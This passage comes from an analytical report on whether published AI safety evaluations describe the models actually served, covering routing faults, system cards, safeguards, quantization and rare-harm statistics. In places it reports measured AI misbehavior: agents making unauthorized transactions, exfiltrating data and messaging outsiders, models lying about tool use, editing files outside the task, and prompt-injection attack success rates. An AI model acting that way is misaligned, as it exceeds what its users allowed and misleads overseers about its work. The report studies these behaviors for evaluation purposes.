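OpenAI's software started adding two extra newlines around the description of the available tools, but the team concluded that they did not affect performance. Laguna's developers, however, warned that a single missing newline can seriously harm performance, so each such difference needs its own test.

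To make the search easier, OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off, and linked each piece of feedback to the hardware that had produced the answer.

OpenAI's investigation missed a separate fault, which the outside developer johnzfitch (2026) traced in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to version 0.43.0 of the Codex command-line program. OpenAI had released that version on 1 October 2025, and its evaluations covered every version from 0.40 onward. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI had published its findings.

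OpenAI disclosed less about its next incident. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote on X in May 2026 that the team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI did not follow up with a formal account, so outsiders don't know whether the cause was the servers, the routing or the instructions. A reply to similar complaints in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* announced a fix without naming a cause.

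### Failures that return an error end sooner

Companies find a routing mistake quickly if it makes requests fail. In June 2025, a wrong rule at OpenAI misrouted much of the traffic for one of its main services, and most requests to that service failed. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) records that engineers removed the rule after 13 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes a similar mistake in December that lasted 78 minutes. By contrast, the misrouted Sonnet 4 requests still received answers, and Anthropic took 30 days to deploy the first fix.

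A fault can also raise customers' costs without affecting the answers. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who work at the gateway software company LiteLLM, describe a bug that broke caching for some Claude Code traffic through Amazon Bedrock for about a week in July 2026. The answers stayed correct, but customers who reported the problem had seen their daily spending double or triple. Customers can measure cost, as they can error messages, without judging the quality of an answer.

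Steps that prevent errors can make the served configuration harder to identify. On 20 July 2026, while an outside provider was returning errors for the GPT-5.3 Codex model, GitHub (2026) reported that it was automatically rerouting traffic, but did not identify the destination in its updates. Users might have reached another copy of the same model or a different model.

### Faults that nobody complains about

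Companies write these reports about their own conduct and choose which incidents to explain, and outsiders can rarely see the logs behind them. A company with several detailed reports may have had more faults than its competitors, or may have been more open about them. The reports are therefore good evidence that a particular kind of fault can happen, but they don't reliably show how often it does.

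Incident reports are least likely to reveal a loss of safety. Developers complain when their code stops working, but someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to. Anthropic's checks in 2025 included safety evaluations, but McAllister gives no refusal rates for the affected servers. The 2026 account gives a measured drop only for the change in instructions, and describes the damage as a loss of coding quality. Neither account shows whether the models became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

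Faulty servers that handle a small share of traffic would have a diluted effect on the overall refusal rate, as they do on task success. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests on correct servers and 90% on faulty ones, and that 0.8% of traffic reaches the faulty ones. The overall refusal rate falls from 98% to 97.94%, which means about 64 extra harmful answers per 100,000 harmful requests. A safety test with 500 prompts, sent through the same routing, would put about four of them on the faulty servers and would usually produce no extra harmful answers.

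## What published evaluations say about the version being served

Most public safety figures for a model come from its system card or model card, a report the developer publishes around the time of release. A customer can rely on a refusal rate in such a report only if the developer tested the same version and safeguards that now handle the customer's requests. Incident reports show that servers can differ from the intended setup for weeks, and customers often can't tell from the published documents what that setup was.

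In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for a "chain of custody", their term for a link that outsiders can check between a published evaluation and the system being served. It matters for this link whether a developer's name for a model identifies a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or is an alias, whose underlying version can change.

A silent update is a change that affects users' results and that the company does not disclose. A new safety classifier (a program that screens requests or replies) can be a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same.

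### A scorecard for nine developers and seven hosts

The scorecard has 29 questions for developers that sell access to their own models. One is whether a customer can call an exact version that will not change, and another is whether the release notes cover changes in refusals. Four more questions apply to hosts. One person answered the questions for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, and for seven hosts, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The scores rest on more than 270 pieces of evidence, each with a web address, an access date and a quoted passage.

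A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

| What the developer does | Developers (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
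| Documents a name that always calls the same snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias currently calls | 2 |
| Marks safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names a fixed, callable snapshot as the version it tested | 1 |
| Lets an outsider trace an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular version | 0 |

Developers publish safety results but rarely tie them to a version that a customer can call. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, names the model family but no snapshot. Eight of the nine developers keep release notes, but mostly to announce new models and prices. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using.

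Anthropic is the developer that names the snapshot it tested, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Anthropic reported that it ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

The zero for tracing an API response depends on how strictly one reads the question. As worded, the question is whether an outsider can match the model in the API to a published safety evaluation. A customer who calls the fixed identifier for Opus 4.7 can arguably do that by trusting Anthropic's label. Abraham and Bucknall also want a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the label match the ones Anthropic tested. Their stricter reading is reasonable, because some Sonnet 4 requests reached the wrong servers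 in August 2025 even though the label was correct.

Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The text lists four developers that document changes in the behavior of individual versions, while the code beside it lists three. The text also calls Cohere the highest scorer, while the ranking puts OpenAI first by 23 points to 22. Both can be right because two questions about chatbots don't apply to Cohere, so it scored 22 out of 35 (62.9%) and OpenAI scored 23 out of 37 (62.2%).

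With a single rater, a few borderline decisions could change any of the small counts. The zeros are more reliable because of the search for counterexamples. All the scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company secretly changed anything. Meta had the lowest total, 8, perhaps partly because its API was open only to a waiting list for some of the study.

### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

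OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 system card reports safety scores for systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but it doesn't match them to the dated snapshots in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An auditor who wants to check a score has to guess which snapshot to call.

If an auditor's score differs from OpenAI's, the cause could be a different snapshot, different safeguards or chance. OpenAI's content policy can't be used to tell which, because it applies to the whole service rather than to a specific version.

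OpenAI did not repeat the GPT-5 thinking model's safety evaluations on GPT-5 Pro, which runs the same model with extra parallel computing for each answer. It judged the thinking model's results to be "strong proxies" for GPT-5 Pro's. That judgment is easier to accept for refusals than for dangerous capabilities, which extra computing could increase.

DeepSeek's API alias deepseek-chat has worked since May 2024 and, according to the company's release notes, stood for ten successive releases over 19 months, each lasting about two months on average. A refusal rate published under that name could have been out of date before most readers saw it.

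DeepSeek kept the same model name so that customers' programs would keep working, and it documented the changes. App developers may well prefer this to rewriting code every two months. Google and Anthropic also state that their aliases move to newer versions, and the host Groq automatically redirects requests for some old Llama models to newer ones. In each case customers can find out that the name is not fixed. But a researcher who reports only the alias has not identified the model, and once DeepSeek points the name to a new version, nobody can repeat the test by calling that name.

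Calling a dated snapshot should fix the weights, but not the rest of the serving path.

### Fable and Mythos, one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, covers two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organizations can directly use Mythos 5.1, which has some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic says which product it used for each test. It tested the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise.

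The card is not entirely consistent about which version was tested. Its introduction to the catastrophic risk tests states that Anthropic ran all of them on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but the details show that several biological and chemical risk scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the training that makes the model refuse. Refusals had been lowering the scores on these tasks. Most of the outside experts who tried to get dangerous help also used a helpful-only version.

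Testing such a version makes sense if the aim is to learn what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. But no customer can buy it, so its scores estimate the model's underlying ability, not the performance of either product.

Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic repeated the tests on claude.ai, its own chat service, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results. Developers who build on the API write their own system prompts, so their apps may do worse than claude.ai did.

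Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, so comparing their scores shows the effect of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and science tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 attempts and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990. The standard errors are about 1.9 and 1.6 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 25. The previous pair of models differed in the same direction, 45% to 42%, which makes a real effect more likely.

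paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a developer's blog post, points out that Anthropic itself attributes the gap to its cyber safeguards, even though the tasks were not about cybersecurity. When these safeguards intervene, another model can take over. paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on this fallback model. If so, a safety test of Fable has to include the fallback model, because some of Fable's users will be talking to it.

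Outside testers ran into the same problem with Fable 5, the previous version. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the second-best result, but only 55.56% when refusals by the safeguards counted as failures, which put it in 94th place. The difference is equivalent to about 74 of the 198 questions. The lower score is closer to what a user with a science question would have received, though the higher one is a better measure of what the model knows.

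On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. On tasks that the safeguards passed to Claude Opus 4.8, the rate was 17.6%, and the overall rate was 22.0%. If *f* is the share of tasks passed to Opus, then

22.8(1 − *f*) + 17.6*f* = 22.0,

which gives *f* = 0.15. Opus therefore handled about one task in seven under Fable's name.

Anthropic's standard settings for capability tests are maximum reasoning effort, default temperature and top-p, an average over five attempts, and a context window of at most a million tokens. This description omits the chip type, precision and cloud platform. Customers may also use less effort. In November, Anthropic replaced the earlier Fable and Mythos pair with version 5.2, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes as one model with two sets of safeguards. The default effort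 for Fable 5.2 is "high", not maximum, according to *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) in the software directory TrustList.

Fable 5.1 scored highest on FrontierCode, a coding test, at medium effort, with 63.6%. At higher effort settings it more often edited files outside the task, which the test counts as a failure. A customer who uses a lower effort setting than the tester might therefore get better or worse results, depending on the work.

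### GPT-6 Astra with and without its safeguards

For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks on the model without the classifiers and other protections it has in OpenAI's products. This was to make sure the model behaves acceptably by itself. ChatGPT users have more protection than these results suggest.

Other tests in the same card used different configurations. The company Gray Swan tested the model's resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file) with safeguards on. Attackers who made 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tested whether the model deceives users, it removed the standard developer prompt that it uses in all its own products to discourage deception.

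One OpenAI experiment shows how much a prompt can matter. By default, OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval. It tested the models in simulated workplaces with and without this policy. The table shows how often, in percent, each model did something it should not have done.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
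|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the overall rate by more than half and unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. A company that built its own agent on Sol without the policy could not rely on the lower figures. Astra's overall rate changed by only 0.4 points, so its results depend less on whether a company includes the policy. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so rates in ordinary use should be lower. Publishing both columns lets readers choose the one closer to their own setup.

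OpenAI warns that the scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch. If Sol's refusal rate in the Astra card differs from the rate in Sol's own card, the model may have changed, or OpenAI may have changed the test or the automatic grader.

The cards also change. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because of a "misconfiguration" in the original runs. OpenAI did not explain the mistake in the changelog. Scores copied from the card before the revision came from a setup OpenAI had not intended.

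Anthropic (2026) has made similar corrections to its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In June it corrected the card's description of one test, which included a grading change that was not used in the runs behind the published scores. According to another changelog entry, some of the card's remarks concern a previous version of the safeguards. The safeguards therefore changed after Anthropic first published the card, while the models' names stayed the same.

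For open-weight models, the developer cannot know what the finished system will be. OpenAI called its document on gpt-oss-120b a model card "rather than a system card" because other companies would build the systems around the model. OpenAI also trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which it tested but never released. Even this version did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability in either field. The test estimates the worst that someone could make of the weights, so it is informative about every host's copy of the model, but it does not predict how often a particular copy will refuse requests.

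### The same model on another company's cloud

A system card usually comes from the developer, but many customers use the model through a cloud provider. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Refusal rates measured on OpenAI's API therefore probably understate how much harmful content Azure blocks, and may also understate how often it blocks harmless requests.

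Cloud providers also keep models available for different lengths of time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock planned to offer it until 10 September, 143 days later. For one of Cohere's models, the gap was 338 days. During these gaps, customers can still use a model that its developer no longer serves, but auditors cannot compare the two services.

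Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision, or number format, of each model, including the 4-bit format of its gpt-oss-120b. Six hosts, including Together AI, met three of the four hosting criteria, so the other five missed only the precision criterion. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents.

Terms of service may keep outsiders from testing whether the served model matches the evaluated one. Six of the nine developers have terms that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could also cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

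Terms of service that restrict benchmarking have not so far prevented independent testing. Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", yet Artificial Analysis publishes an accuracy index for Together AI's endpoints. Such terms matter more to testers that are less established than Artificial Analysis or that compete with the provider, because the provider can choose when to enforce them.

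### Two scores that did not belong to the released model

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its o3 model with results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, from a version that customers could not use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 75.7% with a limited computing budget and 87.5% with a much larger one. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the foundation tested it again and got 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

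OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different version, adjusted for chat and other products. The released model also used less compute per puzzle. Because the weights and the compute budget both changed, the results cannot show how much each contributed to the drop in scores.

In April 2025, Meta launched its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rating, which placed second, belonged to an "experimental chat version" and not to the version whose weights Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized to appeal to voters. The released version ranked 32nd when the site added it.

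Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and OpenAI presented o3 as a preview, so neither company completely hid the difference. Many readers still took the scores to describe the coming product. The mismatch became visible because the organization that ran each test could repeat it on the released model. It is much harder for outsiders to repeat the safety tests in a system card. For instance, they don't have OpenAI's main set of harmful requests, which is based on difficult conversations from its own services.

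### What official rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and places further duties on developers of the most powerful ones. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code covers documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. For the most powerful models, it calls for a new safety report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per answer.

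Abraham and Bucknall object that European rules use terms such as "materially" without tying them to measurable changes in behavior, and they propose numerical triggers instead. The European Commission's guidelines do include an indicative threshold for when someone has substantially modified a model, but it is set as an amount of computing and applies mainly to further training. Adding a system prompt, filter or routing rule requires no training, so the word limit that Anthropic briefly added to Claude Code's instructions would have fallen far below such a threshold.

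American guidance is voluntary and more general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organizations demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to deployment and monitor it in use. This covers the served configuration in principle, but the framework does not specify how a developer should prove to outsiders that the tested and served versions match.

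Developers decide most of the details themselves. Anthropic, for example, tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgment of catastrophic risk on both the version it intends to release and the trend across earlier snapshots. Its compliance framework covers both the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

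## Which safety findings carry over to another configuration

Developers rarely tie a safety result to the exact system that customers call, so anyone who relies on a published result has to argue that the tested and served systems are similar enough for it to carry over. If a tested model refused 98% of harmful requests, a served system close to it should also refuse about 98%. How close it has to be depends on the finding. A small difference in behavior hardly matters for a refusal rate of 98%, but it can make an estimate of a very rare harm useless.

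### What closeness guarantees

Suppose two configurations answer the same prompt, and let *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) be the probabilities that they give the reply *y*. Their total variation distance is

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ_y |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|.

The total variation distance between two configurations' output distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, such as "the reply is harmful". In the earlier example with three possible first tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the probability of "I" by 9.0 points and lowered those of "Sure" and "Here" by 6.0 and 2.9. The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, or about 9 points. The chance of a compliant opening fell by that amount, and no other event that depends only on the first token could have changed by more.

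Testers usually measure the distance one token at a time. Suppose the two configurations' next-token distributions are never more than ε apart, whatever the text so far. Their random draws can then be paired so that both pick the same token with probability at least 1 − ε. Over *T* tokens, the two replies are identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^*T*, which is at least 1 − *T*ε. Identical replies are either both harmful or both harmless, so

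|*P*(harm) − *Q*(harm)| ≤ *D*(*P*, *Q*) ≤ *T*ε.

*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves a slightly stronger version, which replaces the maximum distance at each step with the average over the first model's replies. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026), on making models follow a required format, uses the same bound to limit the error of an approximation.

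If ε is 0.0001 and a reply has 500 tokens, the bound allows a change of 5 percentage points. A refusal rate of 98% in testing would then be at least 93% in the served configuration, which is still informative. But a harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies in testing could occur anywhere from zero to about 5,000 times in 100,000 when served. To guarantee that this rate at most triples, ε would have to be at most 0.00000004.

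Real quantized copies are much further from their originals. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) measure the overlap between two next-token distributions, which is 1 minus their total variation distance. Their strictest standard is an average overlap of 0.99, so ε is about 0.01 and the bound reaches 100 points after 100 tokens. The 4-bit copies they tested from two published methods had overlaps of 0.952 to 0.962, so the bound reaches 100 points after 21 to 27 tokens.

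Those 4-bit copies nevertheless kept 97.9% to 99.9% of the original models' average benchmark scores. Most token changes affect only the wording. When Helcig and colleagues fed replies from Qwen3-8B through a copy averaging 5.7 bits, the two models ranked the same token first at 98.1% of 6,531 positions, and the differences were mostly synonyms and punctuation. A large value of *T*ε therefore means only that closeness alone can't show that a copy is safe. It isn't evidence that the copy is dangerous.

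A limit on ratios would suit rare events better. If each token's probability changes by at most a factor of *e*^η at every step, the probability of any event over *T* tokens changes by at most a factor of *e*^(*T*η). For 500 tokens and η = 0.001, that factor is 1.65. But Du and colleagues measured a typical difference of 0.026 in a token's score between BF16 and FP16, which can change an unlikely token's probability by about 2.6%. Even if no token changed by more than that, the bound over 500 tokens would be about 440,000.

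### What an average distance can miss

Configurations differ more at some points in a reply than at others. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a model with its 3-bit AWQ copy on math problems. The two differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where a chain of reasoning can change course.

Refusals are similarly vulnerable because they depend mostly on the first few tokens. If a new configuration moves the distribution of the first token by 0.5 and leaves the other 499 tokens unchanged, the average distance is 0.001, a tenth of what Helcig and colleagues' strictest standard allows, but the refusal rate could fall by 50 percentage points.

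The measurement can also be inaccurate. Many developers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the total variation distance. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) finds that standard software computes it least reliably for the copies closest to the original. With 16-bit arithmetic, the reported divergence of an 8-bit copy ranged from 0 to 58% of the true value, depending on how much data the tester processed in each call.

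Even an accurate measure of how far a copy diverges from the original doesn't show whether the copy is better or worse. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 quantized copies of one model and 41 of another on coding, math, tool use and other tasks. Across all the copies, larger divergence went with lower scores (correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 for the two models). Among the copies closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

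This drop is partly built into the analysis, because the team defined "close" by a cutoff below which the correlation stopped being significant. Their explanation of it is more useful. If *v* answers on a test of *N* questions change between right and wrong, and a share *f* of those changes are improvements, then

new score = old score + *v*(2*f* − 1)/*N*.

The divergence correlated closely with *v* for one model (0.94 among the close copies) and moderately for the other (0.55), but it predicted *f* poorly. The team did not test refusals, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Kaya's 4-bit copies complied more often for one model and less often for another.

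### A harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in 100,000 replies, and a change in the serving path triples that rate. A service that sends a billion replies would then produce 30,000 such answers instead of 10,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behavior never seen during development can become prominent at this scale.

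The formula used earlier for Anthropic's routing fault gives the number of replies a tester would need from each configuration, for an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% risk of a false alarm:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.00001 + 0.00003) / 0.00002² ≈ 784,000.

Even then, the tester would expect only about 8 harmful replies from one configuration and 24 from the other. By contrast, about 600 replies from each are enough to detect a drop in the refusal rate from 98% to 95%.

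The judge also has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds about 78 false alarms to each total, and the number of replies needed rises to about 4.7 million per configuration. Having a person check every flagged reply would remove the false alarms but wouldn't find the harmful replies the judge missed.

### Rates of behavior belong to a configuration

OpenAI's forecasts show how much the rate of a rare misbehavior can depend on the system around the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies. After the release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic. The table shows six of the results for GPT-5.4, per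 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Some forecasts were very good. For example, the simulation showed the tripling of lies about tools. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The true rate was 21 times the forecast.

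To find the cause of the forecast errors, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations from its own deployment. The model and conversations matched the served system, so any remaining error came from differences in the environment, such as the sampling software and the tools. These differences were the main source of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a mismatch between its sampling pipeline and the one in production, and has since fixed it.

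This is strong evidence that a rate measured on one configuration may not hold on another, because the developer was testing its own model and trying to imitate its own service. It doesn't show that the rate of harmful answers is as sensitive to configuration as the rate of calculator hacking, which depends on a working browser tool. For the nine kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts, the forecasts were within a factor of four of the measured rates.

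The rates also varied while a model was in service, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation. The study left out API, Codex and enterprise traffic, so its rates describe ChatGPT, not the apps that other developers build on the same models.

Across the three releases studied, the simulation correctly predicted whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half. Tests with difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of those 13. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would match GPT-5.2's.

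### Forecasting what a small test will miss

Even the GPT-5.4 sample of about 700,000 conversations could reliably reveal a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 conversations. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate how often rare failures occur without first observing them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from the probability *p* that each test query produces a harmful reply. In the paper's statistical model, −ln *p* for the worst query falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

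For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of a harmful reply and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If *p* is that chance, −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase in queries gives 5.2 and then 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have about a 2% chance. The actual method fits a line to the ten worst queries in the test.

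When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but too rough to show whether a new configuration has tripled the rate of a behavior. The forecasts also apply only to the configuration the researchers tested.

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. About a third of the paper's worst-case forecasts were too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method for such estimates that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

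Other methods make rare replies easier to find. Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies by using importance sampling from an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but shift more of the sampling toward partly written replies that seem likely to end badly.

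In principle, a tester could compare two configurations using Angell and colleagues' samples, weighting each harmful reply once by its probability under the reference and once by its probability under the served copy. This would need far fewer than 784,000 replies per configuration, but it requires exact token probabilities from both systems, which many hosts don't provide.

Rewording a question can change the chance of a harmful answer far more than threefold, even on an identical configuration. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" Of 25 rewordings, the one with the highest estimate, 19%, asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

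### Findings that a model lacks an ability

A finding that a model can't do something dangerous usually still holds when the model is served poorly. A bad chat template, heavy compression or a short reply limit tends to make a model less capable, so these faults are unlikely to give users an ability that the tested model lacked. Anthropic reports the highest score among several snapshots, which adds some safety margin.

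There are two exceptions. A score just below a danger threshold could cross it by chance, since rounding turns some wrong answers into right ones. Refusals can also hide an ability during testing, and a copy that refuses less often would reveal it. Testing a version trained not to refuse deals with the second problem.

The finding is much less reliable when users have more resources than the testers did. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-120b show the size of the effect. In those results, "tools" means web browsing or running code, depending on the test.

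| Test | Low effort, no tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition math (%) | 50.4 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard academic questions (%) | 5.2 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions (%) | 67.1 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1595 | 2463 | 2622 |

The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam at low effort without tools is about a quarter of its score at high effort with tools. Tools made little difference on GPQA Diamond, so the gap on a dangerous task is hard to predict without testing that task. A longer context window could also help an agent on tasks that take many steps.

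Users can also try more often. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each of its simulated network attacks, and no model succeeded. A model with a 9.5% success rate would still fail all 30 trials about one time in twenty, yet an attacker who made 12 attempts with it would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI says its results on hacking challenges are probably lower bounds, because better supporting software or better ways of drawing out the model's abilities could raise them substantially.

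### Worst-case tests

The results of OpenAI's tests on deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b depend less on how the model is served, because the attacker in the scenario would control that. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version on web browsing and biology data from human experts, and another on hacking challenges. Both ran at the highest reasoning effort.

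Ordinary serving faults have little effect on the conclusion that the model stays below OpenAI's danger threshold. OpenAI had already trained the attacker's version of the model to comply, so a faulty template can't make it more willing to help.

The biology version scored below the expert baseline on several laboratory tests, including one on finding mistakes in unpublished procedures. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It did not adopt a recommendation to give the model several attempts on every test and keep the best. An attacker could do that, so the tests may not have reached the worst case.

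OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In one comparison, it tested its own models with web browsing and the rival models without browsing or extra training. The rivals would probably have done better with the same help, so the comparison probably overstates how much OpenAI's model would add, which makes the conclusion more credible. But the conclusion applies only to the open models available in August 2025.

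These tests also leave out everyday harms. A model that is incapable of designing a weapon may still encourage self-harm.

### Reasons to worry less

Most of the measured shifts are small. Most 8-bit copies refused about as often as their originals, and Kadadekar estimated that batching changed safety behavior on roughly one prompt in 600. Helcig and colleagues note that even an unquantized model's scores vary by about 1% between sampled runs. A tester who wants to know whether a served model refuses most harmful requests can often ignore such differences if the chat template and settings are correct.

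This argument is much weaker for rare harms. A change on one prompt in 600 is small compared with a refusal rate of 98%, but it is over 160 times as large as a harm rate of one in 100,000. The comparison is imperfect because Kadadekar used safety test prompts, many of them harmful requests, while most users ask harmless questions. Researchers have not shown that batching or rounding multiplies rare harms in real traffic, but their tests were too small to rule it out.

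Some changes make a model safer, as 4-bit quantization did in several of the earlier tests, but a tester can't assume that a given change will.

Filters outside the model may matter more than any of these shifts. Suppose the harm rate triples from 1 to 3 in 100,000 replies, but a filter blocks 95% of the harmful ones. Out of a billion replies, 1,500 harmful ones would reach users, compared with 10,000 from the original model without a filter. A company with a limited budget therefore has good reason to spend it on filters before trying to eliminate rounding differences.

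But the filter is also part of the served configuration, and hosts do not all use the same one. If one host uses the 95% filter and another does not, users of the second host will receive 20 times as many harmful answers from the same weights. Safety instructions alone may not adequately replace the filter, because OpenAI found that the gpt-oss models were worse than its o4-mini at stopping users from overriding the system prompt.

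## What testing the deployed system would require

If two hosts run the same weights behind different filters, each needs its own safety test, because a result for one establishes little about the other. Companies and outside groups already carry out parts of such a test, though mostly to measure speed or accuracy. A full protocol would have six steps:

1. Write down every served configuration and the share of traffic it handles.
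2. Send the tests to each configuration through the production route.
3. Compare each configuration with the reference, prompt by prompt, against a margin chosen in advance.
4. Decide beforehand which changes call for a new test.
5. Keep testing after release.
6. Give outsiders a way to check which version answered them.

### Listing the served configurations

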